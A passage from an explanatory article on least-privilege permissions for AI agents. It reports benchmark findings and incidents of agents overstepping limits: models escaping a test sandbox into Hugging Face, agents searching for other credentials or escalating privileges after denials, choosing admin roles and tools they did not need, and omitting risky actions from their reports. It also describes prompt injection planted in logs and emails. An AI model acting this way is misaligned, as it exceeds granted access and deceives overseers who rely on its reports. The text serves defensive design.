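D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. In his example, a wire-transfer system in finance and a software release record in engineering share only the Operations division, at depth 1. With F at 1.75, their distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.219. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of finance meet at depth 2, so their distance is only 0.055.

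Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. He keeps the arrow only if the largest relevant distance between the two agents' permissions meets a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself plus everything that the agents it can reach along the arrows can do.

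Suppose the company splits the monitoring agent in two. One agent reads the 200 resources and writes restart requests to a queue, and the other reads the queue and restarts any of the 40 services. Each role is modest, but if the threshold is low enough to count the connection through the queue, the reading agent's effective autonomy is still 240 pairs, the same as when one agent did both jobs. The split helps only if something checks the requests before the second agent acts on them.

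One rule in the design by Parkinson and colleagues forbids a single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. A monitoring agent can easily break this rule once it can restart services, since strangers can put text into a web server's log, the settings the agent reads may be sensitive and a restart changes something. The restart would then need an exception from the owner or a handover that passes only cleaned-up input to a separate session. The company could build the queue to accept only the name of one of the 40 services. Someone who planted an instruction in a log might still cause an unnecessary restart, but couldn't use the queue to send the second agent any other order.

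Parisel's method is theoretical, with an invented example and no data on whether it finds real problems. It deliberately assumes the worst about every connection, so it will flag many that nobody misuses. The distance also doesn't measure harm. Reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero from each other because they concern the same resource. Before a company can use the method, people have to map its resources, label them and decide which units must stay separate. *ToolGuardian*'s experiments point to similar setup work, since writing and validating the rules took more effort than running them.

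### Expanding in stages

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but the models also exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. A narrow role can't contain an agent that gets around the software enforcing it, so the Directorate recommends isolation and monitoring as well as minimal permissions.

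The six agencies' guidance from May sets a stricter limit on expansion, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, even a long record of good restarts wouldn't justify letting the monitoring agent delete databases, and restarting a system that customers depend on may already go too far.

In commercial products, some stages can add much more access than others. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* tells users of Azure SRE Agent to start at the Reader level and move to Privileged after "you trust the agent's behavior". The Privileged level adds contributor roles for the types of resource the agent finds, and those roles can allow much more than restarts. A team can take a smaller step by leaving the agent at Reader and assigning its account one specific role on the relevant resource group.

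The proposal stage gives the owner better evidence than months of accurate reports, because engineers can judge each repair before anyone makes it. But an agent that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 60 proposals in a row right, so after 60 correct proposals an error rate close to 5% is still plausible. To rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence, the owner needs about 300 correct proposals in a row. These figures assume that the engineers check each proposal properly and that future faults resemble past ones.

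### Do narrow roles create the pressure they should resist?

One objection to narrow roles is that they may multiply until nobody can manage them, and that each one adds another check that can block the agent. The blocked team would then grant the broad access that the roles were meant to prevent. Parkinson and colleagues accept part of this objection, agreeing that narrow permissions lead to more requests for approval and that users are likely to approve broad increases to get on with their work.

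Automation doesn't yet remove the problem. In the evaluation with the fictional company, 21% of tasks lacked a needed permission, while the author's limit for real deployment was less than 10%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models tested on AuthBench both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they didn't need. None of these papers measured whether teams with narrow roles later over-grant more often than teams with broad ones.

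The number of roles is easier to control than the number of assignments. If ten agents each have five tasks, a team that writes a role for every agent and task needs 50 roles. Azure keeps a role separate from its scope, so if the agents have the same five kinds of task, the team can write five roles and assign each one wherever an agent needs it. The team may still have 50 assignments to track, but only five roles to write and test.

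Preparing the roles early also weakens the incentive to grant too much access. With the invented times used earlier, having the restart role ready cuts the expected time for the narrow grant from 3.8 hours to 0.9. Most of the remaining time comes from the 20% chance of a further block. The proposal stage can reduce that chance, because the agent will sometimes propose restarting a service that the team forgot to include. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected time is 0.3 hours, 12 minutes more than for the broad role. The team still spends 3 hours writing the role at launch, and wastes them if the agent never takes on repairs.

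The objection is strongest against a company that makes every role as narrow as it can. The evaluation's model required more confidence before granting a high-risk permission than a low-risk one. A company can similarly grant permissions more freely where mistakes do little harm, for instance by letting the monitoring agent restart any of the 200 resources, and keep its strictest limits for deletions and exports.

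## What agents do when access is refused

When a system refuses an agent access, the agent can read the error message and often tries another way to finish the task. Adapting this way is much of its advantage over an ordinary script, but the alternative may involve more access than the task needs. The agent may choose a more powerful tool, use a broader role or look for another credential. Both the agent and the team therefore create pressure to widen access.

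### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehavior. An agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other access tokens without asking for permission. Anthropic considers this dangerous because a token found that way may have been meant for a different task. It classes the case as overeager behavior, where the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.

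Like a password left in a log, a token found this way would widen the monitoring agent's access without changing its own role.

The other case appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. Anthropic doesn't mention any earlier refusal, so the agent may have gone straight to the broad role. It was doing an administrator's job, and its choice resembles that of a hurried team picking a ready-made role.

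Anthropic published both cases to explain the feature that blocks such actions, and they don't show how often agents behave this way.

### How agents respond to real denials

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to simulated everyday errors, such as a missing web page or a denied permission. The agents had simple tasks, such as summarizing a file, and there was no attacker. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent planned, attempted or carried out at least one action that the researchers rated as medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated files, contacting strangers or weakening access controls. The researchers found only one such action in 406 successful runs without errors.

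File permissions blocked the agent in two of the seven error scenarios. In 144 runs of these two scenarios with GPT-5 agents, the researchers counted 66 cases of an agent trying or planning to raise its own privileges. They counted none in the other five scenarios. The test machines made higher privileges available, so the result applies to agents that can obtain extra access.

The agents also left about half of the medium- and high-risk behavior out of their final reports to the user. To find out what an agent did after a denial, a team therefore has to check the logs of the systems the agent used.

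### Choosing a more powerful tool

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite this test of 11 agents in their design for agent permissions.

ToolPrivBench has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools are ordinary, and the other three are more powerful, for instance because they use administrator rights or skip the normal checks. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, so the agent never needs a powerful one.

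The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which it uses a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool remains untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

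Most of GPT-5.2's unnecessary choices of a powerful tool followed a failure. It made such a choice immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make a model less certain that the ordinary tools will work.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios in October 2026 and found a similar effect in two small Qwen models. When every tool worked the first time, the models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With the temporary errors, they used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios.

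The main measure also misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools, because it doesn't count those that come after the agent has tried each ordinary tool once. In the October tests, Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0% on this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. A second call to any ordinary tool would have worked in all of them.

ToolPrivBench shows that an agent may respond to a temporary fault as if it lacked access. If the monitoring agent can't restart a service because the connection dropped, it may try to use more permissions even though they won't help. The benchmark deliberately excludes permission errors, so it doesn't show what agents do after a denial.

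### Overreach without an error

Agents can also choose too much access when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models on requests involving email, online shopping and files. The tests used skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, including which actions are allowed.

For 600 requests, the model had to choose the least powerful skill that was sufficient from a list of 20. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. The models failed mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than the request needed. For another 1,543 requests, Li and colleagues assigned the skill, supplied its full instructions and asked the model to choose tools from a list of at least 56, and failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

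These failures include empty or unreadable answers. Counting only cases where the model chose too much, failure rates range from 43.8% to 61.2%. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in choosing tools but the lowest rate of choosing too much, because 22.8% of its answers contained no usable choice.

The models did worst when the broad tool was easier to use. A narrow tool often needed more details than a broad one, such as the exact folder. On requests designed around this difference, every model failed at least 75% of the time. Ready-made roles tempt blocked teams in the same way, because they are easier to use than narrow ones.

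Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest rates of excessive tool choices in ToolPrivBench, but it made such choices in 56.0% of the FORTIS tool requests. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since FORTIS counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even one that adds little power. Some of ToolPrivBench's powerful tools also have descriptions that mention bypassing normal checks, which could deter a cautious model. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will be restrained with a company's own tools.

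A team cannot rely on a larger model to solve the problem. In FORTIS, GPT-5.4 failed more often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on every type of request, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Instructions, labels and retraining

In October, Parkinson and colleagues compared two simple remedies that agents were free to ignore, testing eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios. The first instructed the agent to use the minimum permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. The second labeled each tool with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, which the agent could weigh while planning.

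The first number in each table cell is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. The second is the percentage it completed without using a powerful tool. A good result has a low first number and a high second number.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 / 6.4 | 40.6 / 5.0 | 29.8 / 11.0 | 16.2 / 12.7 |
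| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 / 11.8 | 48.0 / 14.0 | 21.3 / 24.4 | 6.8 / 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 69.1 | 3.9 / 41.4 | 7.9 / 63.4 | 2.0 / 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
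| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

Labels alone roughly halved the first number for Qwen3.5-397B but hardly changed the second. The model mostly tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. In one article-publishing scenario, it stopped trying the ordinary tools after one error with neither remedy, and after three errors with labels alone. With both remedies, it successfully retried the first tool.

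The instruction did more than the labels to help models finish without a powerful tool. Most models did best with both, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the instruction alone. Even in the best condition, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool.

These remedies sometimes reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed by any means. Using both lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points each for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but raised it for DeepSeek-v3.2. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks in any condition. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This counts as incomplete in the test, but a company may prefer a monitoring agent that wakes an engineer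 to one that uses administrator rights.

The labels worked because they gave agents information about privilege. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant response times, premature use of powerful tools didn't fall significantly for any model, and it rose for some. The labels in the main test always marked powerful tools as higher privilege than ordinary ones, which real labels may not do. In a smaller test on two models, randomizing the labels on 30% of the tools left most of the benefit intact. But an agent that follows labels can also follow a wrong one, so the team deploying it needs to control where they come from.

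Yang and colleagues instead retrained small Qwen models by showing them examples of restrained tool use, then rewarding them for completing tasks with ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of premature use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Retraining had little effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. The largest drop was about 3.3 points, on a tool-selection test for Qwen3-4B.

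That is a reduction of about 38 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 40 for the instruction and labels together in the October study. The comparison is rough because the starting rates differed, but it suggests that a team that can't retrain a commercial model may lose little by using the instruction and labels instead. The remedies can also be combined. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Parkinson and colleagues report that a similar instruction helped more after retraining.

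Retries always succeeded in the retraining exercises, so the models may have learned to expect them to work. In a real outage, retries can fail for hours, and nobody has shown that the models would stay restrained that long.

General safety training does not reliably teach models to choose the least powerful way to carry out a legitimate request. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's premature use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

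### What an agent's request tells the team

When an agent asks for more access, something has stopped it, but the cause may not be a missing permission. The request is weaker evidence of a missing permission if the agent often asks when it already has the permissions it needs.

Suppose the monitoring agent's restarts fail 100 times in a year, 20 times because the agent lacks the restart permission and 80 times because the service is briefly unreachable. If the agent asks for a broader role every time the permission is missing and after 30% of the temporary faults, the team receives 20 + 24 = 44 requests, of which only 45% are due to a missing permission. If the agent asked after only 3% of the temporary faults, about 89% of its requests would be due to a missing permission.

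These figures are invented, and the benchmarks measured the tools agents used, not the access they requested from people. But a team that hasn't tested its own agent doesn't know which of the two situations it is in.

Even when a permission really is missing, the agent may ask for too much. A forgotten restart permission is a single pair, but an agent that requests the role with all 1,000 pairs to get it also asks for 760 that the task doesn't need. The failed operation and the system's error message are better evidence of what is missing than the role the agent suggests.

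An agent's use of a permission is also weak evidence that the agent needs it. If the monitoring agent holds the broad role, it might respond to a dropped connection by changing a setting when a second restart attempt would have worked. A team that builds a narrower role from the agent's log would see the change and could keep the permission to change settings, even though the agent didn't need it.

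### Letting the agent write its own permissions

Some systems let a language model decide what access an agent should have. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents with four settings for handling a denial. In the most permissive setting, a model identifies the missing permissions and grants them, and the agent retries until the action succeeds. A denial then only delays the agent, because no person decides whether the action belongs to the task.

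In another setting, the model drafts the permissions but a person has to approve them. *AC4A* rates permissions written by the user as the most secure, partly because an attacker could manipulate a model that writes them.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, which tests whether models can work out what access an agent needs. In each of 120 realistic tasks, the model reads the instructions, inspects the computer environment and decides which files the agent may read, change or run. Leading models withheld some necessary permissions and also granted unnecessary ones. Access denials would not reveal the unnecessary permissions, because an agent is not refused access it already has.

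Even with a better model, someone would still need to decide which permissions to grant, because a task can have more than one smallest set, meaning a set from which no permission can be removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches a company's Microsoft email, files and other data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so choosing between them affects security. The paper recommends showing them to whoever approves the grant. If the agent chooses, that person may never learn about the alternatives.

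People make poor choices too, as the insecure fixes by system administrators show. An agent's draft could save them time and might sometimes be narrower than what a hurried engineer would write. But if the agent can also apply the draft, the team has let it decide its own permissions. Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code's auto mode block an agent from modifying its own permission settings.

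## From a denied action to the smallest sufficient grant

When a system refuses something an agent tried to do, the team can avoid most over-grants by following the same procedure each time:

1. Work out whether the refusal comes from a faulty configuration, a task that has grown or an action outside the agent's purpose.
2. If the action should go ahead, find the narrowest change that permits it.
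3. Have someone who doesn't carry the deadline approve the change.
4. Set a time at which the access ends.
5. Test that the action now works and that nearby actions still fail.
6. Record the reason.

A team that skips straight to the permissions may find a narrow way to allow something the agent should never do.

### Why the system refused

The team can decide how to handle most denied actions by checking the agent's written purpose. If the company has assigned the monitoring agent its restart role but left out one of the 40 services, the configuration is wrong, and the team can fix it without changing the agent's purpose. If the written purpose still covers only watching and reporting, a refused restart means the task has grown, and the owner needs to agree before the team grants the permission. If the agent tries to delete a database, the team should leave the refusal in place and find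 out why the agent tried, since it may have misjudged a fault or followed an instruction planted in a log.

Cloud platforms can supply some of the evidence. Google Cloud's Policy Troubleshooter takes an account, a resource and a permission and lists the policies that determine whether access is allowed. An allow policy grants roles, a deny policy prohibits particular operations, and a principal access boundary limits which resources an account can reach. If no allow policy covers the action, somebody may have forgotten to grant it. A deny rule or a boundary is more likely to be deliberate, so the team should ask whoever wrote it before adding an exception.

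The same platform also makes it easy to skip the diagnosis. An access request lists a person, a role and a resource, and links to a panel where the administrator can grant the role, add the person to a group that already has access, or refuse. The panel doesn't offer a narrower role, so an administrator who thinks one would be enough has to find or write it separately.

### How Multiview finds the narrowest change

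Shen and colleagues built Multiview to search for narrow fixes automatically. An administrator gives it the denied request, and it experiments on a virtual copy of the system to protect live data.

Multiview first locates the cause of a denial by switching checks off. A request for a web page, for example, may have to pass both the web server's rules and the file system's. Multiview switches off all the checks in one of these components and repeats the request. If the request still fails, Multiview rules out that component. It then runs similar tests on individual files or tables, and on the rules that protect them.

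Multiview then relaxes the rules responsible for the denial. It can change the subject, for instance by adding the user to another group, allow the user more actions on the same object, or write a new rule that grants access only to the object the user needs. To compare the resulting configurations, Multiview represents each configuration c as the set R(c) of all combinations of user, action and object that c allows. Configuration c₁ is at least as secure as c₂ if R(c₁) ⊆ R(c₂), meaning that c₁ allows nothing that c₂ forbids. Multiview drops any change that allows everything another change allows and more.

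The monitoring agent shows how this works. Once the owner has agreed to restarts on 40 services, the team could:

- add the agent to an operators' group that holds all five operations on all 200 resources, which adds 800 pairs
- add restarts to the role the agent already has on all 200 resources, which adds 200 pairs
- write a new rule for restarts on the 40 services, which adds 40 pairs

Each smaller set lies inside the larger ones, so the rule for 40 services is the narrowest. Full write access would add 760 pairs the task doesn't need, or 95% of the 800.

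Finally, Multiview replays requests before and after each change and reports what would become accessible. An exhaustive test of a university department's course websites would have required 5.05 billion requests. Multiview tested only the users and files each change could affect, so checking three possible fixes took 18,348 requests and less than 29 seconds.

Shen and colleagues tested Multiview with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students on five problems based on real cases. For each problem, ten people had Multiview's report and ten didn't, and a security expert judged the fixes. With the report, insecure fixes fell from 22 of 50 to 1 of 50, and average diagnosis time fell by 62%.

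The report made the most difference where the safe fix was hard to see. Nobody made an insecure fix to the easiest problem, even without the report. In another problem, which resembled the case of Alice and the applications folder, 70% of the participants without the report granted too much access. Four of them added the student volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also open financial records. One participant who had the report made the same mistake after ignoring its explanation of what the change would expose.

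All five requests were legitimate, so the study didn't test whether people would recognise a request they should refuse. Multiview solved 89 of 112 real cases, and 12 of the 23 failures involved SELinux, a Linux security layer it doesn't cover. Developers have to write code for each program before Multiview can adjust that program's settings, and the tested versions cover file systems, web servers and databases rather than cloud roles. A team with a blocked agent can therefore copy the method more easily than it can use the tool.

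### When no grant is the smallest

When a task has more than one smallest set of permissions, counting the permissions can't show which set is safer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. To read a project's metadata, an agent can hold either a permission that covers 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across 27 services. A company worried about damage to its data would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might prefer the permission that covers fewer services.

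Language models can help draw up the options, but they are less good at choosing among them. In the same paper, six leading models chose from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four of the paper's risk measures, which count operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers.

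### Tools that narrow an agent's access

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for the smallest sufficient grant when an agent works in a person's email, calendar or files. Many of these services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on an account within named scopes, each of which permits a fixed list of calls. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers every planned call with the lowest total weight, where a scope has more weight if it permits more calls. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best set, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls fall under more than one scope.

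The user can refuse the permissions MiniScope proposes, or allow them once, for the session, or always. Session permissions expire when the session ends, but scopes allowed "always" stay in force. MiniScope treats those scopes as fixed when it calculates what to add, so it can limit new excess access but leaves any existing excess in place until the user removes it.

Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check how ChatGPT and Claude connected to popular services in 2025. They found six connections with more access than their functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's interface listed read-only functions for Gmail, but the connection also requested permission to change and delete messages.

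MiniScope doesn't check whether the agent's plan is right. In one example, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly determines that this requires full access to the mailbox, and only the user's refusal prevents the deletion.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also controls the details of each tool call, so a rule can allow messages to one colleague and block messages to everyone else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

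For the monitoring agent, Progent's rules could start by allowing restarts on the 40 services, then narrow to the one that has failed. That change would need no approval, but adding a 41st service would.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even with every expansion approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. The experiments measured attacks on single tasks, though, and don't show whether Progent slows the growth of access over months. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wrongly approves an expansion can still give an agent more access than it needs.

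OAuth scopes control the type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not its details, such as the amount or the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authorising only the specific operations that a user's task implies. In the paper's own tests, this method allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Surapani and colleagues warn that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include requests beyond what the user intended. They also want researchers to measure false denials and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a method stops.

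Teams can't assume that their existing software does any of this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorised.

### An approver without the deadline

A broad grant suits the blocked team, so the approver should be someone who can refuse without missing a deadline of their own, such as the person responsible for the 40 services. That person also knows which restarts would interrupt customers. If approval takes days, the team will look for a way around it, so the company needs a deputy approver and a target response time.

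The approver should see the task, the refused operation and resource, the available grants, and what else each grant would allow. A risk rating alone isn't enough. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes a task on Microsoft Graph that either of two permissions would allow. One permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which software can request an operation) and the other reaches 11. Microsoft rates both level 4, its highest risk level.

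Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the system issuing the access explain the request from its own records. The agent's explanation is less reliable because an attacker's instruction may have shaped it.

### Temporary elevation

According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator sets up temporary elevation by creating an entitlement that specifies who may request access, which roles they can receive and the longest time they can keep them. The entitlement can also require a reason and approval from named people. Anyone eligible can then request a grant for a fixed period. *privilegedaccessmanager v1*, Rust Digger's copy of Google's technical description, also lists accounts for automated tasks among the service's uses.

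The restart role for the monitoring agent already has no surplus pairs, but the agent doesn't need it between repairs. Suppose the agent makes six repairs in a 30-day month and gets the role for 30 minutes each time. Multiplying the added pairs by the hours they are active gives a rough measure of exposure:

| Grant | Pairs added | Surplus pairs | Hours active | Pair-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
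| Full write access, standing | 800 | 760 | 720 | 576,000 |
| Restart role on 40 services, standing | 40 | 0 | 720 | 28,800 |
| Restart role on 40 services, during repairs | 40 | 0 | 3 | 120 |

Narrowing the role cuts exposure by 95%, and granting it only during repairs removes more than 99% of the rest. If each elevation covered only the failed service, the total would fall from 120 pair-hours to 3. But the time limit doesn't make a mistaken restart during those three hours less harmful.

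The benefit of temporary elevation also depends on who can activate it. If the agent can activate the role at any time, an attacker who controls the agent can too. But if a person has to approve each repair, a service that fails at 3 a.m. may wait until morning. The company could let a separate health check activate the role automatically when one of the 40 services fails, and send any other request to a person for approval.

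The time limit should cover an ordinary repair with some margin. If access ends partway through a multi-step repair, the agent may leave the system in a worse state than before, and the team will face another denial under pressure. Access can also last slightly past its limit. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* notes that a role's removal takes time to spread through Google Cloud's systems.

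A grant needs an expiry even if the system checks each action. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorisation at the moment of use from least privilege over a grant's lifetime. A system could correctly authorise every restart the monitoring agent makes and still leave the restart role in place for months after the last one.

### Renewal by habit and automatic approval

A maximum duration limits the length of each grant but not the number of consecutive grants. If someone renews an eight-hour elevation three times a day, the restart role is active all month and its exposure returns to 28,800 pair-hours. The agent has the same access as it would under one standing permission, but the 90 temporary grants in the records look more careful.

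A team can guard against this by requiring a new reason for each renewal and counting the renewals. Frequent renewals may mean that the task has grown or that the time limit is too short, and the owner should decide which. The team could then create a standing restart role with a named owner and a review date, which could be more honest than renewing a temporary role indefinitely.

Approval can fail in a similar way. If 99 of every 100 requests are routine, an approver who accepts everything without reading is right 99% of the time and may not hear about the exception for months. Adding a second approver won't help much if each expects the other to read the request. The company can instead write down the conditions that make a request routine and let software approve requests that meet them. People then see fewer requests, and each is more likely to need a decision. Someone still has to test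 the conditions, because the software would approve every request that meets a faulty one.

### Emergency access

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets someone bypass the usual approval when waiting would cause serious harm. It normally grants more access than temporary elevation because the responders may not yet know which permission will fix the problem. Common safeguards are an immediate alert, a short expiry and a review afterwards.

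At the marketing software company Emarsys, staff need a colleague or manager to approve extra access during business hours. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* says that during on-call hours they get full access without approval, though the access still expires and leaves an audit record. This avoids waking a manager for every fault, but it grants full access based on the time of day, whether or not there is an emergency. If the company with the monitoring agent copied the rule and had 40 business hours a week, access would need no approval during the other 128 hours. With faults spread evenly over the week, about 76% of repairs, including simple restarts, would qualify for full access.

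Companies can also limit what on-call staff may request. Damian Sztankowski, whose employer manages cloud systems for many customers, describes such limits in *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*. Engineers on ordinary duty can request one of five typical entitlements, and those on call can request only the on-call one. Only the network security group can request the entitlement that contains its highly privileged roles.

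Routine use can make emergency access riskier than the standing role it was meant to avoid. One emergency grant that gives the monitoring agent full write access for four hours adds 800 × 4 = 3,200 pair-hours. If the team used one every day for a month, the total would be 96,000, more than three times the exposure of a standing restart role, and the grants would also allow deletions and exports. When people repeatedly use emergency access for the same repair, the company should create an ordinary role for that repair.

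An agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency itself, because it might do so after a brief connection error. Often the on-call engineer can use the emergency access to make the repair without changing the agent's permissions.

### Testing the boundary and recording the reason

A successful restart shows that the grant is sufficient, but not whether it is too broad. To check that, the team should also try to restart a service outside the 40, and try to change settings, delete and export on one of the 40. All of these attempts should fail. While the restart role is active, exactly 240 of the 1,000 pairs should be available and the other 760 refused. After the role expires, only the 200 read permissions should remain.

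It's safer to run these tests on disposable copies, because a test deletion may unexpectedly succeed. Google Cloud also offers simulators that test changes to roles, deny policies and access boundaries before they take effect. Testing can reveal permissions left over from earlier attempts to fix the denial, which the team should revoke.

The record should let someone who wasn't there decide later whether the access is still necessary. Google's sample access request gives the reason "I need access to example-project to complete my work", which would fit almost any request. For the monitoring agent, a useful record would include the owner's decision to extend the agent's purpose to restarting failed services, a list of the 40 services, the approver's name and the expiry. It would also include what should end the access early, such as another system taking over the restarts. If the team rejected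 a broader role, recording why could keep the next engineer from granting it.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system that would make extra access harder to keep and repeated requests harder to ignore. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner and the organisation's security staff. In their example, a read permission lasts at most 60 minutes and a write permission 20. Each loan draws on a budget that refills over time:

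cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

The weight w is again 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier h grows when the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones. The multiplier s grows as the session nears a forbidden combination, such as the three restricted properties together. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third whatever the budget. These properties stay attached to the session even after the agent gives up the access, because the agent may retain what it read.

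The agent sees the costs while it plans and can return access early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws all access above the baseline. If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system asks the owner whether to add it to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues stress that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but doesn't show that it can safely hold it all the time.

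A simulated coding agent illustrates the design. It has a budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 a minute. To repair a failed build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, while taking both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In a second simulation, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. The system blocks the agent from publishing anything and combines its 22 further requests into one question for the owner.

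Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate how the design behaves, and they say the simulation is not an empirical result. The simulated attack shows a weakness of the budget, since the agent could read eight private repositories before losing access. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can take seconds, and they advise either forbidding actions that cause irreversible harm or requiring approval for each use.

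The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold. With the example's settings and no extra credit from the owner, an agent can use at most 600 + (5 × 60) = 900 units in an hour, equivalent to holding five write permissions for the whole hour. But this limit holds only if all the agent's access passes through the system, and a forgotten password inside a tool would bypass it. The ban on dangerous combinations also depends on somebody having labelled the resources correctly. An attacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from doing its proper work.

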